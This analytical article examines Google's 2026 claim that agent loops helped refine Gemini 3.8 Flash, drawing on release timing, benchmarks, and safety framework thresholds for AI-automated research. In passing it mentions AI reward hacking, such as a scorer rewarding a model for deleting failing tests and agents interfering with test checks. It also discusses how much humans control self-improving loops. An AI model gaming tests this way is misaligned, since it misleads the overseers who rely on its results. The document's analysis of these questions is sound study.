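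They also argued that Google's leaders did not believe strongly enough in advanced AI to reserve chips for it. They estimated that Google was selling more than 20% of the TPUs it would ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, Gemini's competitor. The July note said that Google "lacks the religious conviction necessary for building RSI". Cai's report on Brin, published five days after the August article, suggests that at least one powerful person at Google had that conviction. Both accounts, however, describe a laboratory short of chips.

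Google continued to say that the model was in testing. A spokesperson told Nolan this for an article published on 10 August, three days after SemiAnalysis declared the model cancelled. Nolan counted three missed deadlines for 3.5 Pro, including the June promise and a date in mid-July. Only the June promise is known to have come publicly from Google.

On 14 August, 爱范儿's *谷歌不再追逐前沿，DeepMind 或大幅裁员* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr, went further than SemiAnalysis. It claimed that Google DeepMind would stop pursuing frontier models and concentrate on Flash, with no new Pro model planned in the short term, and that it might lay off a third or more of its staff. Google had not replied to the site's questions when it published. Two days earlier, Cai had reported almost the opposite. Reuters interviewed seven people and concluded that Google had reorganized as part of an effort to regain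 the lead in AI models. 爱范儿 responded that Reuters's account of Brin's push was out of date.

Separating Google's short-term releases from its longer-term plans makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Google released no Pro model that summer and put out one Flash model after another, as 爱范儿's sources said it would. But Pichai had told investors three weeks earlier that Google was pretraining Gemini 4 and needed much larger base models, and he wrote on 5 August that the company was "committed to being at the frontier". Google would have had little reason to start its most ambitious training run if it had given up on large models.

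爱范儿 also reported that Google DeepMind's core team had never used Gemini as its main model for daily work, although Google required other teams to use it. If so, Google's statement in May that it was already using 3.5 Pro internally was weak evidence that the model was nearly ready, because staff can try a model long before they prefer it to the alternatives.

### Why a flagship can lose to its own small model

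By early September, according to Shao, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Google discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough over Flash.

A candidate is a version of a model that a developer considers for release. A developer can make many candidates from one pretrained base by varying the data, practice tasks and settings in post-training. Google could reject several of them and still be working on 3.5 Pro, so the Journal's account does not confirm that Google cancelled the model. The account also makes Google's official statement less reassuring, because a company can truthfully describe a model as "in testing" while rejecting every version it tests.

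A larger model costs more per answer than Flash, so it has to beat Flash by enough to justify the extra cost. Suppose it must score at least 5 points higher on some test. A candidate that scores 60 passes if Flash scores 52, but fails if Flash improves to 57 before the candidate is ready.

Flash was improving quickly that summer. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash for coding, AI agent projects* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash arrived on 13 August, three weeks after its predecessor, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) puts its introductory price per token at half of 3.6 Flash's original price. Google now had to justify the cost of a Pro model against a better and cheaper Flash. It did not say at the launch when 3.5 Pro would come out, according to Zhitong Finance's *Google launches the new version of Gemini Flash* (2026). Before the next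 release, the Journal reported that Google's engineers had found Gemini 3.8 Flash better than Anthropic's Opus in internal tests, though Android Authority's summary notes that the report did not specify which version of Opus.

| Date in 2026 | Flash release | Days since the last one | State of Gemini 3.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | In internal use and due "next month", according to Google |
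| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 | June promise missed; Google says the model is in testing (Axios) |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23 | Google gives no release date (Zhitong Finance); SemiAnalysis has called the model cancelled |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | Unreleased; Google's website still lists it as "coming soon" (Shao) |

Two features of how Google builds its models would have made Pro's margin over Flash harder to keep. Changes to Flash need less computing power, so Flash can go through more rounds of improvement while a Pro candidate is still in training. Google also distils its larger models into Flash. If it used unreleased Pro candidates as teachers, some of each gain in Pro would have passed to Flash, raising the standard that Pro then failed to meet.

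A flattering explanation for Google is therefore that Flash improved so quickly that the missing flagship was no longer worth selling. This could explain why a candidate failed against Flash, but not why, according to Cai's sources, the flagship also lagged behind rivals in internal tests. In August Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Gemini 3.6 Flash, then Google's strongest released model, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. A large model only slightly better than Flash would probably have trailed several of those competitors too.

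## What Google said on 2 September 2026, and how Fortune reported it

Google made the claim in one sentence of a launch post that was otherwise about prices, test results and security. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* presents the general-purpose Flash and Flash Cyber, a variant for finding and repairing security flaws. Google offers Flash Cyber only to selected defenders. According to the post, both models have the same "foundational intelligence" and were "further accelerated by long-running agentic loops", which Google had "designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". The post does not use the term "recursive self-improvement", but one of Google's researchers used its abbreviation on X that day. The next day, Fortune wrote that the company "says it is getting close".

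### What each phrase commits Google to

Only "further accelerated" describes an effect, and Google does not say what went faster or by how much. It probably meant development, since Google opens the post by noting that this was the third Flash release in six weeks, but it could also have meant that the loops made the models more capable. "Further" suggests that the loops added to progress Google was already making by other means.

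Google doesn't say how long its "long-running agentic loops" ran. Two days earlier, Google (2026) had described teams of agents in its Antigravity software that "collaborate, critique, and iterate over hours or days". Using Gemini 3.7 Flash, these teams had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and built a detailed processor simulator from scratch. They were not training Gemini, but their results make it believable that Google could leave agents to work on a checkable technical problem for days, although such a run can still be a supervised loop.

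"Designed to" describes what Google built the loops for, which was to evaluate and refine models, but not how well they did either. If the loops accelerated the releases, they must have achieved something, but they may have been much better at evaluating than at refining. For example, an agent that found a hundred faults overnight would speed up a release even if engineers then had to fix them.

"Recursively" is the word in the sentence closest to RSI, and also the vaguest. In programming, a recursive procedure calls itself. In looser use the word means roughly "again and again", so a loop that tests a model, adjusts it and tests it again is recursive. In Wen's stricter sense, the adjusted model would also have to be better at carrying out the next round. *RSI时代将至* ("The RSI era is coming"), an article by 龙 for Wallstreetcn, describes such a chain, in which model A devises an algorithm for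 training model B, B improves the training process for model C, and C finds a better method of reinforcement learning. Google doesn't say which model ran its agents, so its sentence fits both the loose and the strict sense.

The sentence is important because of the phrase "the underlying models". These loops worked on Gemini itself, whereas the ones Google had shown in May and August worked on a video game and a robotics model. The phrase also counts against another interpretation that appeared in China within a day. 龙 took the loops to be the finished model checking and improving its own results as it works. Similarly, *谷歌邪修Gemini 3.8 Flash！险胜DeepSeek，姚顺宇：RSI一大步* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 量子位, suggested that Google was using loops to make up for the model's limited intelligence. Google does describe something like this elsewhere in the post, where it says that 3.8 Flash takes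 extra reasoning steps and calls tools repeatedly. But those steps improve one answer and don't change the model's weights.

### The other causes Google named

In the next sentence of the post, Google says that "a number of innovations" drove the gains in coding and reasoning. It names only one, "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". The loops may be among the others, but Google doesn't say so.

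Security training could well improve coding in general. A model has to follow data through many files to find a flaw in a large program, and then repair it without breaking anything else. Automated tests can check much of this work, for example by testing whether an attack still works after the repair, so these tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning.

Further down, Google attributes 3.8 Flash's performance gains to "a core design choice", which is that the model "works harder". It warns that the model may use more tokens, and suggests that developers who want to save computing power choose a lower effort setting or stay with 3.7 Flash. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using more computation on each answer. That part is evidence of a better way to build models only if the loops taught the model to work like this, which Google doesn't claim.

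Google does not say how much each of these causes contributed. It could have measured the effect of the loops by training the same model without them and published the difference. When it announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it did give a figure, a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The September sentence describes a more direct kind of help and is much harder to check.

### From "agentic loops" to "getting close"

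The term RSI came from Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind. On the day of the launch, Yao wrote on X that Gemini 3.8 Flash was "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI", as Shao reported. The line, adapted from Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon, presents the model as a modest advance and the method as the achievement. Yao may know how well the loops worked, but the post is one employee's slogan and includes no definition or measurement.

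According to 新智元's *谷歌DeepMind，已经破解RSI?* ("Has Google DeepMind already cracked RSI?"), a second DeepMind researcher, Sicong Jiang, who works on RSI agents, wrote that this was what it looked like when the RSI flywheel began to compound. Google had not claimed compounding, in which each round of improvement helps the next.

In Fortune, Shao called Google's sentence a more direct claim about model development than those in its earlier Flash announcements, which is fair. But Shao leaves out "designed to" when quoting Google, so the quotation says that the loops "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Shao later writes that, according to Google, the loops refined the Gemini models themselves, which presents the loops' stated purpose as a result. The change is fairly small, because Google did say that the loops had helped.

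The summary line shown with the article in search results and on social media changes much more. In it, Fortune wrote that Google "says it is getting close to 'recursive self-improvement'". In the article, Shao wrote only that Google was pointing to its pace of releases as a sign that it was "increasingly in the forefront" of RSI. A company can be ahead of its competitors and still be far from the goal. Shao defined RSI as a model that improves its own code and produces ever more capable versions of itself, which is nearly a closed loop. She wrote that what laboratories do now is only "somewhat similar" and usually involves a good deal of human oversight. Anyone who read the summary with that definition in mind would think Google had announced that it was close to a closed loop.

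Google's executives made no such announcement in their reported remarks that week. Plumb (2026), in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, reported for VentureBeat that Pichai promised "significant leaps" over 3.7 Flash in his launch post on X and praised the new model's low cost and security results. Also on 2 September, Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* reported on Logan Kilpatrick's interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu doesn't mention self-improvement in the passages it quotes. His closest remark is that "the steps have started becoming faster" after the team learned how to train an agent that can code.

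Kavukcuoglu also gave an ordinary explanation for the pace. He said many of the ideas in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 went back "like a year or more", and that Google was pursuing several lines of work in parallel and combining them as they began to produce results. If Google ran four 12-week projects with evenly staggered starts, for example, a new model would come out every three weeks without any project becoming faster. Kavukcuoglu added that Google still used the same basic methods, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, but he declined to discuss architectural innovation with Kilpatrick.

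On the public record of early September, "getting close" is Fortune's paraphrase, not something a Google executive said. Google executive Jasjeet Sekhon had come closer to saying it a month earlier, predicting RSI within a couple of years but saying that existing technology did not qualify. Sergey Brin said only in October that the Flash models had already shown AI helping to build its successors, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声：AI正开始“自己造自己* (2026).

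Others exaggerated Google's sentence far more. By 13 September, an article by 新智元 was telling Chinese readers that it meant Google might already have achieved RSI and used it to raise Gemini's version number by 0.1. The article also misquotes Google at one point as saying that the loops "distil" the models. Distillation is a specific technique that the launch post doesn't mention. The article argues that people could not keep up with a new version every three weeks, but Kavukcuoglu's parallel projects show how they could.

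新智元 wrote its article because an anonymous account had posted a screenshot that appeared to show a model with "rsi" in its name on one of Google's systems. 新智元 acknowledged that nobody had verified the screenshot and that it might be a prank. Google had not commented. Even if the screenshot were genuine, it would show only what Google had named a model.

### What the loops may have done

Google did not explain in the post how agents refined the models. The agents could have sorted the models' failures, written practice tasks and scorers, generated training data, or tuned the training recipe, including the mix of data and settings such as how strongly each batch changes the weights. Finding faster kernels, as AlphaEvolve did, would not fit the word "refine", because faster kernels speed up training and are not meant to change the resulting model.

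Google may have combined several of these. Kavukcuoglu's account in November included both tuning settings and generating training data, according to Faisal, but Kavukcuoglu was explaining the progress of Gemini 4, and Google may have used agents less widely in August. OpenAI had made a narrower claim in July, saying that its model GPT-5.6 Sol could help with the post-training of a smaller model and had saved researchers weeks of work, as 新智元 reports. Google did not specify a stage of training or how much time it had saved.

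The loop below is an illustration with invented numbers, and Google's loops may have worked differently.

1. Researchers give the agents a candidate version of the model, a goal (to repair faulty programs more often), a limited amount of computing power and a set of 1,000 repair tasks. The candidate solves 600 of them.
2. The agents read the records of the 400 failures and group them. In 150 cases, the candidate changed the right file but never ran the program again to see whether the change had worked.
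3. The agents write 2,000 practice tasks in which the obvious first repair usually fails. They discard any task that the candidate always or never solves, because reinforcement learning compares better attempts with worse ones and learns nothing when every attempt earns the same grade.
4. The agents train two copies of the candidate with equal computing power. One copy practises on the old tasks alone, and the other on a mixture of old and new.
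5. A separate program tests both copies on 1,000 tasks that the agents have never seen. If the copy with the new tasks does better, it becomes the candidate, and the agents return to step 2 to work on another common fault.

The comparison in step 5 is easy to get wrong. If a model's true success rate is 60%, chance alone typically shifts its score on 1,000 tasks by about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. 龙 imagines laboratories training 100 or even 10,000 versions at once and keeping only the best. If 100 versions are all just as good as the old model and their errors are independent, the top scorer will on average score about 4 points above its true rate, and an agent that keeps it will have improved nothing. Testing the winner again on fresh tasks fixes this, but a long-running loop uses up fresh tasks quickly.

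People can control such a loop at several points. They choose the goal, the final test and the limit on computing power, and decide whether to release the result. They can also read a sample of the practice tasks, and might find a scorer that gives a model full marks for deleting a failing test instead of repairing the program. But Google could equally have left everything between the first step and the release to agents. A loop that stops every evening for approval and one that runs untouched for a week would both fit Google's sentence. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, published in October, hints at the company's usual practice. By then, agents could do most of the writing and repair of production code, but people had to review each change before it went in, according to IT之家.

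The illustrated loop is recursive in the strict sense only if each new candidate takes over the agents' work. If Gemini 3.7 Flash does that work throughout, the candidate improves but the agents stay the same. A new candidate acting as the agent may detect faults that the previous one missed and write better practice tasks. Even then, the gains could shrink from 3 points to 2 and then to 1, because the agents deal with the easiest faults first. To show that its loops compound, Google would have to publish the gain from each round at a constant cost.

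Google's sentence supports the middle degree of RSI, a supervised loop. It describes more than assisted development, because agents evaluated the models over long runs and at least tried to refine them. It is a safe inference that people set limits and checked the results, since Google designed the loops for a particular purpose and credited other innovations alongside them. The sentence does not support a closed loop, because Google did not claim that agents had produced 3.8 Flash without its researchers, or that 3.8 Flash would produce the next model.

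## What the tests and safety documents show about Gemini 3.8 Flash

Public tests can show how much better Gemini 3.8 Flash was than its predecessor, and how much of the gain remains when both models spend the same amount on each task. They can't show directly whether AI agents helped to build 3.8 Flash. If the loops had greatly improved how Google builds models, 3.8 Flash should stand out from the Flash releases for which Google credited no such loops, but on the published figures it doesn't. Google's safety documents give the company's own judgement of how well its models can do AI research.

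### Results on long coding tasks

In the launch post, Google claimed that 3.8 Flash "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long programming tasks. An agent receives a request and a copy of an existing program, and has to make a working change on its own, without internet access. Datacurve, the test's developer, wrote the 113 tasks from scratch for 91 active open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve never submitted the solutions to those projects, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Hand-written programs grade the work by checking how the changed software behaves. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, version 1.1 runs these checks in a clean copy of the environment, which makes it harder for an agent to pass by interfering with the tests.

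Each model attempts every task four times. Shao reported that 3.8 Flash at high effort and Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort each passed about 74% of their attempts, with overlapping error ranges. With 452 attempts per model, chance alone could easily move a score of 74% by 4 points in either direction, so these results don't show which model is better.

The costs were far apart, at an average of $2.36 per task for Gemini and $11.84 for Opus. These averages include failed attempts, so dividing them by the pass rate gives the cost of each success:

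- Gemini 3.8 Flash: $2.36 / 0.74 ≈ $3.19 per solved task
- Claude Opus 5: $11.84 / 0.74 = $16.00 per solved task

Gemini cost about a fifth as much as Opus per solved task, even though it used more output tokens and took more steps. It was cheaper because of its low price per token, which Google had halved until the end of 2026. If the leaderboard used that introductory price, a solved task would cost about $6.38 at the standard price, still well under half as much as with Opus. This is an impressive result for a small model, but it doesn't show that agents did any research, because a low price can come from a small model, efficient chips or a company's decision to accept thin margins.

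The trend across the Flash models is more informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model card for the July release, gives Gemini 3.5 Flash a DeepSWE score of 37%. The next card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), gives 48.6% for 3.6 Flash and 65.3% for 3.7 Flash. The three releases after May improved on their predecessors by about 12, 17 and 9 points. The gain was largest for 3.7 Flash, which Google attributed to developer feedback and algorithmic innovations, and smallest for 3.8 Flash, the first Flash model it credited partly to loops.

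A model that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, so a fairer measure is the percentage drop in failures from one release to the next. That drop was still larger for 3.7 Flash, at about a third, than for 3.8 Flash, at about a quarter. The comparison is rough because Google published the earlier scores itself, while the 3.8 score comes from the public leaderboard. Google may also have used loops on earlier models without mentioning them.

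Google was also catching up. In July, 3.6 Flash scored 49%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67% at a lower price per token. A laboratory that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that have worked elsewhere. Google had also been moving researchers and computing power into coding since the start of the year, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Shao cites. This would have produced large gains even without agents refining the models.

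### How much improvement remains at equal cost

Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash, its fourth Flash model* (2026) put 3.8 Flash at 59 on its Intelligence Index, up from 56 for 3.7 Flash and 52 for 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 got the same score when run below their maximum effort. Competitors scored higher at full effort, and 3.8 Flash ranked tenth.

The fourth Flash model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, has no comparable score. It received 55 points in May (Artificial Analysis, 2026), more than 3.6 Flash later received, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the Index in between. Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale again. In September, 3.8 Flash scored 57 at medium effort, but a later page, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemini 3.8 Flash (Medium)*, gives it 30 at the same setting.

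3.8 Flash scored three points higher than 3.7 Flash, but at high effort it cost about 40% more per task at the same price per token. It produced 30% more output tokens, an average of 48,000 per task, and took more turns on tests of agent work. Extra turns add to the cost because an agent normally resends the earlier conversation to the model with each one.

A model can score higher by working longer, without becoming any better. Suppose a model repairs half of all faulty programs on its first attempt and can run a test to check each repair. If it gets a second attempt at the others and again repairs half, its score rises from 50% to 75% and its average cost rises by half. Its weights haven't changed, and the developer has learned nothing about building a better model.

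Improvement of this kind also can't continue for long. If every release raised the cost of a task by 40%, the same task would cost about 29 times as much after ten releases.

However, training can teach a model to use extra time well. A poorly trained agent may repeat the same mistake or stop too early, no matter how many tokens it is allowed. To separate the effects of better training from those of higher spending, one has to compare the two models at the same cost. The 3.7 Flash figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

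| Effort setting | 3.7 Flash: score | 3.7 Flash: cost per task | 3.8 Flash: score | 3.8 Flash: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | – | 52 | $0.24 |
| Medium | 53 | $0.26 | 57 | $0.41 |
| High | 56 | $0.40 | 59 | $0.58 |

For about 40 cents, 3.7 Flash scored 56 and 3.8 Flash scored 57, so at equal cost the three-point difference shrinks to about one. Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. At about 25 cents, 3.8 Flash scored one point lower than 3.7 Flash but also cost slightly less.

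Going from medium to high effort raised 3.7 Flash's cost by 54% and its score by 3 points. If every further 54% increase in cost had also added 3 points, 3.7 Flash would have scored about 58.6 with the larger budget of $0.58 per task, almost the same as 3.8 Flash. The actual increase would probably have been smaller, and 3.7 Flash has no higher effort setting on which to test this. Still, both comparisons suggest that most of 3.8 Flash's measured gain came from doing more work on each task.

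The gains were largest on tasks that a program can check, where an automated loop would be expected to help. 3.8 Flash scored 45% on a test of tool use in banking, 12 points more than its predecessor, and improved on coding in a terminal. On HLE-Verified, a set of expert questions from many fields, it rose only from 53.6% to 54.9%. But ordinary reinforcement learning depends on the same kind of checking and would produce the same pattern, as would a model that took more steps.

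### Why three intervals cannot show acceleration

The four Flash releases were 63, 23 and 20 days apart, which adds up to the 106 days in Shao's headline. The intervals shortened each time, as one would expect if AI were speeding up its own development.

However, three intervals of different lengths can occur in six orders. If there were no trend and each order were equally likely, the intervals would still shorten every time in one case out of six, or 17%. Researchers commonly treat a pattern as evidence only if the probability of it occurring by chance is below 5%, and no three intervals could meet that standard judged by their order alone.

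The evidence that the loops had an effect is even weaker. The first release Google credited to them came 20 days after the previous one, and the interval before that was 23 days. A holiday or a crowded launch calendar could just as well explain the three-day difference.

Release dates also depend on how much improvement a company waits for. Google could have skipped 3.7 Flash and released one model in September with a seven-point gain on the Index. Instead it released two, with gains of four and three points, and so appeared to move twice as fast. The rate of improvement hardly changed, at about 0.17 points a day for 3.7 Flash and 0.15 for 3.8 Flash. By then Google was planning to release new models every month, as The Decoder had reported in July. That policy would shorten the intervals whether or not research became faster. Even a much longer run of shrinking intervals would not establish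 the cause.

### The model card for 3.8 Flash

Google did not mention the loops in the model card for 3.8 Flash, though a model card would be a natural place to explain how agents had refined a model. Google DeepMind writes there that 3.8 Flash "is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash" and refers readers to the 3.7 card for the architecture, training data, hardware and software. The 3.7 card in turn refers them to the 3.6 Flash card.

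"Based on" could mean that Google continued training 3.7 Flash itself or that it reused the same pretrained model. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash both have a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 and came out less than three weeks apart, so Google almost certainly did not pretrain a new model in between. The improvement probably came from post-training, which is the stage a refining loop could most easily work on, but also the stage where human researchers would make a quick improvement.

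The card also reports that 3.8 Flash performed about as well overall as 3.7 Flash in Google's automated safety tests, but that its score on a test of harmful answers across several languages worsened by 5.4 percentage points. Google called this a slight regression, and its manual review found that the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. Training for one skill can weaken other behaviour whether people or agents run the training, so the regression does not indicate what the loops did.

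### AI research in Google's safety framework

Google found that 3.8 Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities" compared with 3.7 Flash in the domains covered by its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous abilities. Those domains are AI research, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version of 17 April, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. It sets two for AI research:

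- **Acceleration level 1.** Google or others have used the model to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- **Automation level 1.** The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

The acceleration level depends on results, so a supervised loop could reach it while people still choose the goals and check the work. Google gives no number for "substantially" and doesn't specify the historical rate. The automation level is close to a closed loop, although people could still decide what the automated teams work on. Google recommends exceptional security for a model at that level, because anyone who obtained it and had enough computing power might quickly develop far more powerful systems.

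In August Google found that 3.7 Flash had reached neither level. According to the model card, it could handle single coding tasks but could not link them into a complete research project without human intervention. It did not even reach the lower alert threshold, which Google uses to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. 3.7 Flash did reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity.

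Each DeepSWE task starts with a request that someone has already written and ends with a program that checks the answer. A researcher also has to decide which experiment is worth running, notice when a result is misleading and choose what to do next. A model can therefore get much better at DeepSWE and still be unable to carry out a research project alone.

Google inferred its result for 3.8 Flash largely from the one for 3.7 Flash. Under the framework, a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the reasons for considering the model safe. Google decides this by looking at factors such as the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run shorter versions of its safety tests. It concluded that 3.8 Flash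 was "unlikely to reach" any of the levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) records the same reasoning in May, when Google relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The finding seems to conflict with the launch post, in which Google reported large gains in coding and credited "rigorous training" in cybersecurity, one of the framework's domains. Both can be true if "material" refers to progress towards dangerous levels of ability and not to ordinary test scores. In that case, the model could have improved considerably without reaching those levels, including some improvement at AI research.

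### What the safety finding implies about the loops

Google assessed what 3.8 Flash can do, but a model's abilities are weak evidence of how it was made. Agents could have done much of the work on a model that is better at legal analysis or customer service but no better at AI research. The loop could therefore be productive even though 3.8 Flash has no new research ability.

Google reported no material increase in 3.8 Flash's performance in the domain that covers a model's ability to help produce better models. This counts against the idea that self-improvement was already compounding, because each new model would then have to be better at producing the next. Small gains could have gone unnoticed, especially if Google ran only the shorter tests, but this is the closest thing to public evidence on the question, and Google would have benefited most from the opposite result.

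The August assessment also makes it unlikely that 3.7 Flash could have run the loops by itself. If Google used that model, people or the surrounding software probably linked the separate tasks, for example by fixing the order of steps in advance. Google expects acceleration to come about in much this way, from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A test of one model by itself could underestimate what such a system can do.

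Google has better evidence than any benchmark provides on whether its models speed up AI research. It notes in its framework that it may judge the two AI research levels partly by its own progress in speeding up research, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into this than it does. If the loops had made AI progress at Google substantially faster, whichever model ran them should have met the definition of acceleration level 1. Google did not report that 3.7 or 3.8 Flash met it. Either the speed-up was too small to count, or an unreleased model ran the loops, or Google interprets "substantially" very strictly.

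The public documents don't show which of these is right. The framework's precautions cover risky internal uses of a model that reaches one of the AI research levels, but Google publishes model cards for models it releases. If a model reached a critical level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google would aim to inform government authorities, but it makes no similar commitment to tell the public. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April version an improvement overall but objects that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

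## How commentators read the claim beside the missing flagship

In September 2026, Google credited agent loops for a small model but still had no new large one. Some commentators concluded that Google was behind and that talk of recursive self-improvement changed nothing. Others thought that small models were easier to improve with loops, or that cheap models were better business. A few expected the loops to put Google back in the lead.

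These explanations lead to different expectations for Gemini 4, by then the next flagship. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Android Authority wrote in *Gemini 3.8 Flash could land any day now* (2026) that Google might skip straight to a Gemini 4 Pro that seemed far from complete. A day later, 爱范儿 reported that Gemini 4 was in post-training.

### Google was behind

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was the bluntest. Shao reported that Wang wrote on X that week, "I really hate to say it, but…gemini who?" after Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 had overtaken all of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

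Wang was promoting a rival product. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on the same day as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Wang called Meta's model "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that he had already posted "Gemini who?" in July, six weeks before Google said anything about loops refining Gemini, so the joke was never a judgement on the loops. But Gemini 3.8 Flash did rank only tenth on the Index, which Meta does not run.

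People with no rival model to sell had reached similar conclusions. In May the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is* (2026) that the model was probably the best at its speed, but he saw no reason to prefer it to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when speed didn't matter. The technology writer M.G. Siegler argued in July that Google had been too timid a few years earlier to release what it had built, and that its problem was now bureaucracy. In September 量子位 summed up 3.8 Flash as "dim, but hard-working" and relayed a user's complaint that it did badly on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test released only in late August. New tests are valuable because developers have had little time to tune their models to them, but this was one user's complaint about one test.

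Customers were impatient too. In *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained that Google had released no flagship in eight months. The complaint overlooks Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, which another user called "very outdated". A third guessed that Google could not release a model that failed to compete with the latest frontier models. That guess is close to the Journal's account of the discarded candidates.

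If slow decisions and a late start on coding explain why Gemini 3.5 Pro is missing, Gemini 4 should also arrive late and trail the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, especially at coding. Loops that let agents finish experiments overnight would not help much, because they wouldn't shorten a month of approvals.

But the same bureaucracy had just released three Flash models in six weeks. Google may have been changing by then, since 爱范儿 reports that DeepMind's new management had told its teams to develop and release models faster. Gemini 3 had briefly led the field after its release in November 2025, so Google had lost its lead in less than ten months and could conceivably regain it as quickly.

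### Small models are cheaper to change

Shao suggested that Flash models might be easier to improve with loops than Pro models because, as the Journal's sources had said, each change takes less computing power, so several teams can try ideas at once.

The saving arises because larger models take more computation to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6ND calculations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. On the same data, a model ten times as large therefore takes ten times as many calculations to train.

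Google doesn't publish the sizes of its models. Suppose, though, that Pro is ten times as large as Flash, and that Google can afford either 100 experiments on Flash or 10 on Pro. If one idea in 20 works, the chance of finding at least one good idea is:

- with Flash, 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%
- with Pro, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Agents make the difference more important. They can propose ideas faster than people can, so the number tested depends on the supply of computing power rather than ideas.

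Speed also helps, because a loop built around a fast model can get through more rounds in a day. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write out every attempt before the scorer can grade it, and a long programming task may take thousands of tokens. 量子位 describes 3.8 Flash as the fastest model on the market, with nearly twice the output speed of the second-fastest, a Meta model.

爱范儿 made the fullest version of this argument, calling Flash something like Gemini's "high-speed development branch". It said that making models larger brings smaller gains than it did a few years ago, while reinforcement learning and training in tool use matter more. In its account, Google can test such methods on Flash and put the successful ones into a release within about three weeks, but updates Pro only when the gain is large enough to justify the cost. 爱范儿 thought Google had arrived at this arrangement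 by accident because the flagship was stuck, and had become good at fast post-training as a result.

Google's security results offer some support. On CWE-Bench, a test of repairing security flaws, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded on its first attempt 47.2% of the time, against 47.8% for the best frontier model. A small model can evidently come close to much larger ones on a task that a program can check.

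Small models take less computing power to change at every laboratory, yet other laboratories still released large ones. The coding-tool company Kilo noted that companies "from Anthropic to Meta" had launched flagships in the same week as 3.8 Flash. The computing power that experiments require can explain Google's missing flagship only if Google had unusually little available for research.

There is evidence that Google was short of computing power. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported in May that Google's computing resources had become so valuable that its own AI researchers had to queue for them. Google had agreed to share its chips with other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, so part of the supply was going to Wang's employer. According to Cai, Pichai told analysts in July that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure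 to relieve the shortage of TPUs for training and products.

Large models may also face a delay unrelated to training. Gizmodo's *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping* contrasts Flash with frontier models, which must go through an opaque White House vetting procedure. If Flash models are exempt, Google can release them more often even if they are no easier to improve.

The argument's implications for Gemini 4 depend on whether methods found on Flash also work on a larger model. If they do, Google can search for them cheaply on Flash and apply the best ones to the flagship, which should then improve a lot in one step. If they don't, Flash will keep improving every few weeks while the flagship gains little from the loops.

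### Flash was better business

Shao also saw a commercial motive. Google said on its second-quarter earnings call that customers were using about 22 billion tokens a minute through its API, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. It also said its supply of computing was still constrained. A model that needs less computing per token lets Google serve more of this demand. Pichai called Flash the "sweet spot of performance and cost".

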